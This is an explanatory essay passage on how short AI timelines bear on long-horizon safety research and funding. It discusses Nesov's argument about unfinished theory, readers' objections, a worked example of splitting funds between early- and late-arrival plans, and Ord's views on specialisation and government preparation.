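Research that would take people decades to finish may still be useful if dangerous AI arrives early. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that if AI systems take over the research, they could use the unfinished theory to decide which questions to pursue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

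One reader accepted that an unfinished theory is better than none, but thought a short deadline would still make it only about a tenth as useful. Even a tenth of the value is enough to affect the funder's choice. If AI arriving in 5 or 10 years leaves the programme unfinished and worth 4 points, compared with 40 if finished, its overall value rises from 8 points to 10.4, which is higher than the measure's.

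The same reader had stronger objections. Time spent on theory can't be spent testing current models, and a mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers. People who have spent years on theory also have an obvious motive to believe it will be useful. Nesov's argument is most convincing for work that explains a problem clearly or shows how to check an answer, because both would help even if the proposed solution were wrong.

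Nesov's readers also asked whether anyone would give the unfinished theory to an AI system. One thought AI companies would control most of the computing power, so theorists would have to persuade company leaders that their questions were worth pursuing. Another expected at least one company to keep selling access to its best models, which would let theorists do the work themselves. If the first reader is right, theorists should spend more time explaining their work to the companies. In either case, theorists have reason to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering, because AI may soon make the engineering much easier.

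Funders can also divide their money between plans for early and late arrival. Suppose half the money buys 70% of a plan's benefit, because people do the most useful work first. If funders split the money evenly between the measure and the programme, each would cut the risk by 5.6 points, for a total of 11.2, compared with 8 if all the money went to either one. If half the money bought only half the benefit, splitting it would gain nothing.

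Individuals don't have to split their time this way. Ord prefers them to specialise, with some preparing for early arrival and others building institutions that will matter in ten years, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. Someone who can improve a company's safety testing this year should probably do that, while a young civil servant who might run a department in 2036 shouldn't resign just because dangerous AI could arrive before then.

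Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too much. A commenter on *Broad timelines* disagrees about the second group. In the commenter's experience, researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never consider how anyone would solve them if AI came soon, so they implicitly assume it will come late. Funders could find out who is right by asking every applicant for the earliest arrival date at which their project would still help, and comparing the answers across the projects they fund.
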